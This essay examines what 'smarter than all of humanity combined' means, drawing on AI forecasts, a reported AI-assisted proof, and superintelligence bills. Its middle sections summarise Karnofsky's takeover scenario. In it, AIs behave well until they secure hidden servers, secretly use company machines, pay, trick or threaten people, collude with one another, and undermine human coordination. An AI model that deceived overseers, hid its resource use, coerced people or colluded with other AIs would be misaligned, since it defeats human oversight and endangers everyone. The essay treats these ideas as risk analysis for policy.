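At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Elon Musk said AI might be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and would be by 2027 at the latest. NDTV's *Will Have AI Smarter Than Any Human By Year End* (2026) quotes him as adding that AI would be "smarter than all of humanity collectively" by 2030 or 2031.

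Musk had made a similar pair of forecasts before. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) quotes his April 2024 forecast that AI would be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025, and that the "total amount of sort of sentient compute of AI" would exceed all humans in five years, or by 2029. In July 2026 he was still forecasting a five-year wait, according to *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years* (Ingham, 2026). The date for beating a single human has clearly slipped. It is harder to tell whether the date for beating all humans has slipped too, because the 2024 forecast was about computing power and the Davos one was about being smarter.

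To check the computing version, we would need an estimate of the brain's computing power as well as a count of chips. Kurzweil's two estimates for one brain differ by a factor of 1,000. Musk said in 2024 that AI hardware was growing at least tenfold a year, a rate that would cover a factor of 1,000 in about three years or less. The choice of estimate could therefore move the date when AI meets the benchmark by about as much as the interval between Musk's two milestones.

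The Davos version of Musk's forecast needs an interpretation of "all of humanity combined." If the phrase means pooled separate efforts, a test could have 10,000 people each work alone on 100 new problems in 2031, and the AI would have to solve more of the problems than they solved between them. The best argument for using this reading in a forecast is that the forecaster can write down the whole test today and anyone can run it later. This reading also fits the order of Musk's dates, because a pool that keeps its best result never does worse than its best member.

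If the benchmark is humanity as organised, the bar for AI is the existing record, so nobody has to run a test. For the forecast to come true, AI would need to hold most of the records people care about by 2031. This reading is probably closest to what a listener in Davos had in mind, but it allows AI to beat humanity collectively before it is smarter than every individual.

Something like this happened in November 2026, when Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis. Musk responded that "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived", in a post that GeenStijl's *Super Intelligence in het StamCafé* (2026) reproduces. Yet Jin reported in *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года* (2026) that two months earlier Musk had expected AI to surpass people in all areas by the end of 2027 or, at the latest, 2028. So on one famous problem, AI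 reached the milestone for 2030 or 2031 about four years early, but it had not yet reached the easier-sounding one, if that one covers every area.

It is also unclear who should get credit for the proof. Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, wrote that he guided Claude through the proof before it "began to leave me in awe" (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). A forecaster therefore has to specify that the people on the human side work without AI.

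Ideally coordinated humanity is a poor benchmark for a forecast with a date. If the date were 2031, nobody could tell that year whether AI was better at open-ended work such as cancer research than people would be if they coordinated ideally.

The interval between the two dates has no fixed length either. Suppose the first AI to match the best expert at everything arrives at the end of 2027. On an eye chart, a group can do no better than its best reader, so there is no interval. On tasks where output adds up, the AI's owner needs enough copies to outproduce eight billion people. Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, estimated that whoever trains the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. If the number is 400 million and grows tenfold a year, the copies outnumber humanity after 16 months. If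 it is only 4 million, they take 3.3 years at the same growth rate. Musk's interval is somewhere between two and five years, which could be right for apple picking but would then be wrong for nearly all other tasks.

### A conflict is not an exam

Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy at the time, used those copies in a different argument. He claims that AI could defeat all of humanity combined without being smarter than humanity, or even much smarter than one person. By "defeat" he means that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He leaves aside whether they would want to, and assumes that people have somehow built AIs that coordinate with each other to overthrow humanity. He then asks what would happen next.

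In Karnofsky's main scenario, each AI can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so the developer can run many copies as soon as the first one exists. Karnofsky estimates that these initial copies would number over 1,000 times the staff of Google or Intel and over 100 times the US armed forces, including reserves. The copies could then earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one, until there were billions of them.

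Karnofsky expects the AIs to behave well until they have somewhere safe to run, which would make it harder to stop them by switching off servers. They could pay, trick or threaten people into renting servers and buying property for them, or secretly use a company's machines while making it believe the machines were busy with its own work. They could then recruit more people, develop weapons and break into computer systems around the world from a fairly small protected base.

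Karnofsky estimates that this fleet would at first equal about 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. People would greatly outnumber the AIs if everyone dropped what they were doing to fight them, but not everyone would. If less than 5% of the workforce took part in the defence, the AIs would outnumber the defenders from the start.

The same point came up in an online discussion of the term "overwhelming superintelligence". Its proposer wanted a name for AI so far ahead of humanity that people would have to change fundamentally to keep up, perhaps by augmenting their own intelligence. One commenter replied that if people used only a fraction of their power against an AI, it might win without being as smart as all of humanity. Another thought the most cautious approach was to compare all machine intelligence with the human intelligence that people can coordinate effectively.

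A third commenter objected to the word "superintelligence" because whether an AI can overwhelm us depends on our countermeasures as well as on how clever it is. Someone suggested "takeover-capable AI" instead, and noted that individuals have taken over large parts of the world while being smarter than those around them in only limited ways. The proposer agreed that the state of the world matters but saw this as an advantage of the term, because it points to two ways to stay safe. We can choose not to build such an AI, and we can make civilisation more robust.

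We can write the commenters' point as a simple condition. Let H be what all people could do with ideal coordination, c the share of it that they actually bring to bear, and A what the AIs can do. The AIs win if

A > c × H.

If c is a tenth, an AI side with just over a tenth of humanity's full strength is enough.

Unlike an exam candidate, who can't lower anyone else's marks, an AI in a conflict can try to reduce c, and this may be much easier than increasing A. Suppose a landlord wants to raise the rent of 100 tenants, and the increase will fail if at least 60 of them refuse to pay. Together they have far more money than he does. But if he pays 41 of them £50 each to accept, only 59 are left to refuse, and the increase goes through at a cost to him of £2,050. A tenant who suspects that her neighbours have already taken the money may settle for less.

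Most of the methods in Karnofsky's scenario keep people from acting together against the AIs. Recruiting allies moves people from the human side to the AIs' side. Threatening a political leader can stop everyone who waits for that leader's orders from acting. Keeping the size of the threat unclear gives governments a reason to wait.

An open attack might lead even countries that can't agree on fishing quotas to cooperate against a common enemy. This is presumably why the AIs in Karnofsky's scenario mostly wait. He expects some warning signs but compares the situation to civil wars and revolutions, in which people can quickly go from not fighting to fighting once they see a chance of winning together.

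For arguments about conflict, the natural reading is therefore humanity as it would actually be organised under attack. Today's records don't show how well humanity would perform under those conditions. An AI's high score against pooled human results doesn't show this either, because the AI and the people in the pool weren't trying to stop each other.

Karnofsky's premise gives the AIs a large advantage because it assumes that they coordinate well. A rebellion would need far better teamwork than AI agents managed in the experiments described earlier. His answer to people who expect a balance of power between AIs that belong to different companies and governments also relies mostly on this assumption. He argues that if the AIs all take the same side, only the total numbers and resources of AIs and humans matter. If they take different sides, many of them may help to defend us.

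### Could people strengthen their defences first?

A commenter on MIRI's essay *The Problem* argued that this help could change the outcome. If AIs about as good as people at software, security and research exist for several years before wildly superhuman ones, banks and power companies, for example, could use them to find security holes in their systems before the superhuman ones arrive. That would raise both H and c in the condition above.

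*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, also rejects the view that the future depends only on whether developers give AI the right goals. It argues for preparing in other ways as well.

How much preparation can achieve depends on how quickly the danger develops. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* describes two ways superhuman AI might take control. It might destroy humanity rapidly, or it might gradually accumulate power and resources until people had little say. In a rapid attack, people would have to rely on their existing institutions, but a gradual takeover would give them time to improve those institutions. The AIs might use the same time to make them worse.

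Karnofsky's scenario addresses this too, because the AIs that people rely on for defence may be coordinating with the attackers. A bank that let those AIs inspect its systems would then be helping the attackers find a way in. So the disagreement is largely about whether people can trust AIs of roughly human ability, and how many years people can work with them before much stronger ones arrive.

Ideally coordinated humanity is a useful benchmark in risk arguments, although nobody expects to see it. If an AI could defeat people as they are now organised but not people at their best, better organisation could in principle remove the danger, so spending money on emergency plans and treaties makes sense. If an AI could defeat even ideally coordinated people, no reform would be enough, and we would have to avoid building it or be very confident that it would never turn against us. This distinction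 is probably the strongest argument for the ideal reading. Google DeepMind's definition, which compares AI with a "well-coordinated" group, is closer to the ideal benchmark than definitions based on today's institutions are.

Real defences, however, would fall well short of what ideal coordination would allow. A government that assumed ideal coordination when deciding which AIs were safe could therefore approve one that real defences couldn't stop.

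### What the laws and statements measure

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, published a Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this can happen "safely and controllably", along with strong public support. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, including five Nobel laureates. Legislators have since tried to turn the idea into law, with very different definitions:

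| Text | What makes an AI superintelligent | Who it has to beat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statement on Superintelligence | it significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | each person or everyone together, not specified |
| *A Narrow Path* | it exceeds the collective capabilities of all humans | everyone together, organisation not specified |
| Sanders and Casar's US bill | it matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could disempower humanity | an unspecified human, or humanity in a conflict |
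| Sobel's UK bill | it could seriously damage national security by defeating or evading the authorities | the armed forces, government, intelligence services and police |

The Statement's wording is ambiguous in the same way as "heavier than all the people in the lift", which can mean heavier than each person or heavier than all of them together. This does little harm in a petition, because people can support a prohibition without agreeing exactly where superintelligence begins. But an inspector would have to settle that question before deciding whether a particular model is illegal.

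*A Narrow Path* is a plan by the campaign group ControlAI, which also drafted the UK bill. Its introduction describes AI companies as trying to build something they believe will surpass all humans collectively. The plan aims to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years, starting with measures countries should adopt immediately. But it leaves building a proper science of measuring intelligence until its third and last phase. For the first 20 years, regulators would have no reliable way to measure an AI against humanity's collective ability, so the prohibition would have to depend on something else.

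The US bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar has the opposite problem. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The summary doesn't specify which humans. If it means the average adult, the ban might apply to models that people use every day. Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) that on the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model that the company's president said could be powerful enough to count as AGI.

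When Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill three weeks later, Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, described the definition as covering a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability. If the bill dropped "match", the threshold rose slightly, but the definition still doesn't specify whose ability the AI has to exceed. This matters because the bill would pause the most advanced AI only until a new federal department had written safety rules, but would ban superintelligence permanently. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. If the threshold is low enough, the permanent ban would cover most of the AI that the pause is meant to cover.

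ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in the UK in September 2026, defines a superintelligent system by its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" four kinds of authority, without comparing intelligence. This fits the reading of humanity as organised, but includes only the organisations that would have to respond. Its advantage is that it compares AI with something that exists and that officials know well.

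An official still can't test it directly, because that would mean letting an AI try to overthrow the government. The bar also varies by country, so even under a shared definition, a model might be banned as superintelligent in a small state with few police but legal in a large one. A government that cut its intelligence services could also make a legal model illegal, even if the model hadn't changed.

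Small differences in wording also matter. Under the bill's list, getting round one of the authorities could be enough, if it led to serious damage to national security. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes a separate proposal that defines superintelligence as AI able to "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". The "and" means that an AI must be able to do all three, which is much harder.

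### Would a high bar trigger the rules too late?

Suppose AI becomes dangerous when it has a tenth of humanity's combined capacity, the top of Karnofsky's range for his initial fleet, and its capacity grows tenfold a year. A law that applies only when AI exceeds all of humanity will then take effect a year after the danger begins. If the authorities need another year to prove their case, the AI will have ten times humanity's capacity by the time of the verdict, which may then be impossible to enforce.

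The growth rate is a guess, but the problem doesn't depend much on it. Any rule that takes effect only after people have lost the ability to control an AI relies on them still being able to control it.

One solution is to lower the bar in the definition, though the Sanders and Casar bill shows the drawback. ControlAI's bill instead keeps a high bar for superintelligence and regulates the steps that lead to it. Ministers would have to list computing power as a monitored resource and also list four "precursor skills": attacking computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons. Working to automate AI research, or deliberately working to materially improve an AI at one of these skills, would count as helping to develop superintelligence, which would carry a maximum sentence of life in prison.

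Officials could test for these skills without knowing how well eight billion people coordinate. But the skills are mostly useful, so the rules would also restrict many beneficial uses. An AI that finds holes in a bank's software can help the bank or rob it, and one that can acquire money independently may do so by running a shop. The bill is unlikely to pass in any case. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that private members' bills very rarely become law in Britain.

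An earlier US bill, introduced by Senator Josh Hawley in September 2025, would also require oversight before superintelligence arrives. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up a programme to test advanced AI systems for dangerous behaviour. Companies that refused to comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill identifies these systems by how they were trained, so a company could know whether the rules applied before anyone had compared its model with a human.

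Proposals for international AI treaties often cap the computing power that developers may use for training, which inspectors could check by tracking chips. But developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computing power, so a cap that was cautious when governments agreed on it may allow a dangerous system a few years later.

### The case for dropping the phrase

Many of the workable rules never mention humanity's combined intelligence, so perhaps everyone should stop using the phrase "all of humanity combined" and name tasks and groups instead.

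The vocabulary is in a bad state. In September 2026, President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that artificial intelligence would be renamed "super intelligence", Cappelletti reported. The term would then cover even simple AI systems such as spam filters. Two months later, Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, warned of superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field", in a post that Giella quotes. The number means little without a unit, but Wang's concern about losing control doesn't depend on it.

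The Riemann hypothesis shows the advantage of naming a task. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky, who called it the mathematical result that people had named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. He added that with earlier results, one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. Because this task was named in advance, nobody could object that it had been chosen afterwards to make the AI look good. A check in Lean also settled whether the proof was correct.

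Named tasks also make mistakes easier to see. According to Yudkowsky, a week before a proof arrived, forecasters still expected it in 2035. Everybody could tell that they were wrong by nine years. The same error in a forecast about "all of humanity combined" would be much harder to show.

Musk could predict that by the end of 2031, AI will solve at least 25 of 50 problems that specialists list today before any group working without AI does. Karnofsky could restate his worry as a claim that AIs on one large company's computers could take control of ten national power grids while the usual staff were on duty. A law could ban any model that passes a particular test of weapon design. In each case, people could disagree about the answer without first agreeing on what "humanity" means.

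But developers can train their models for any task on a published list, and the models may then pass without improving much at anything else. ARC-AGI-2's designers suspect that something like this happened to their puzzles. Keeping part of the list secret helps, but then outsiders can't check whether the secret tasks are sensible.

A list also leaves out whatever its authors didn't think of. A 1990 list of computers' dangerous abilities would probably have included breaking codes but not running a social network. People who worry about superintelligence mostly worry about an AI that is good at everything, including things nobody listed, and the vague phrase at least covers those. The phrase is also easier to campaign with, since a petition about ten power grids and a test of weapon design would probably not have attracted 50,000 signatures.
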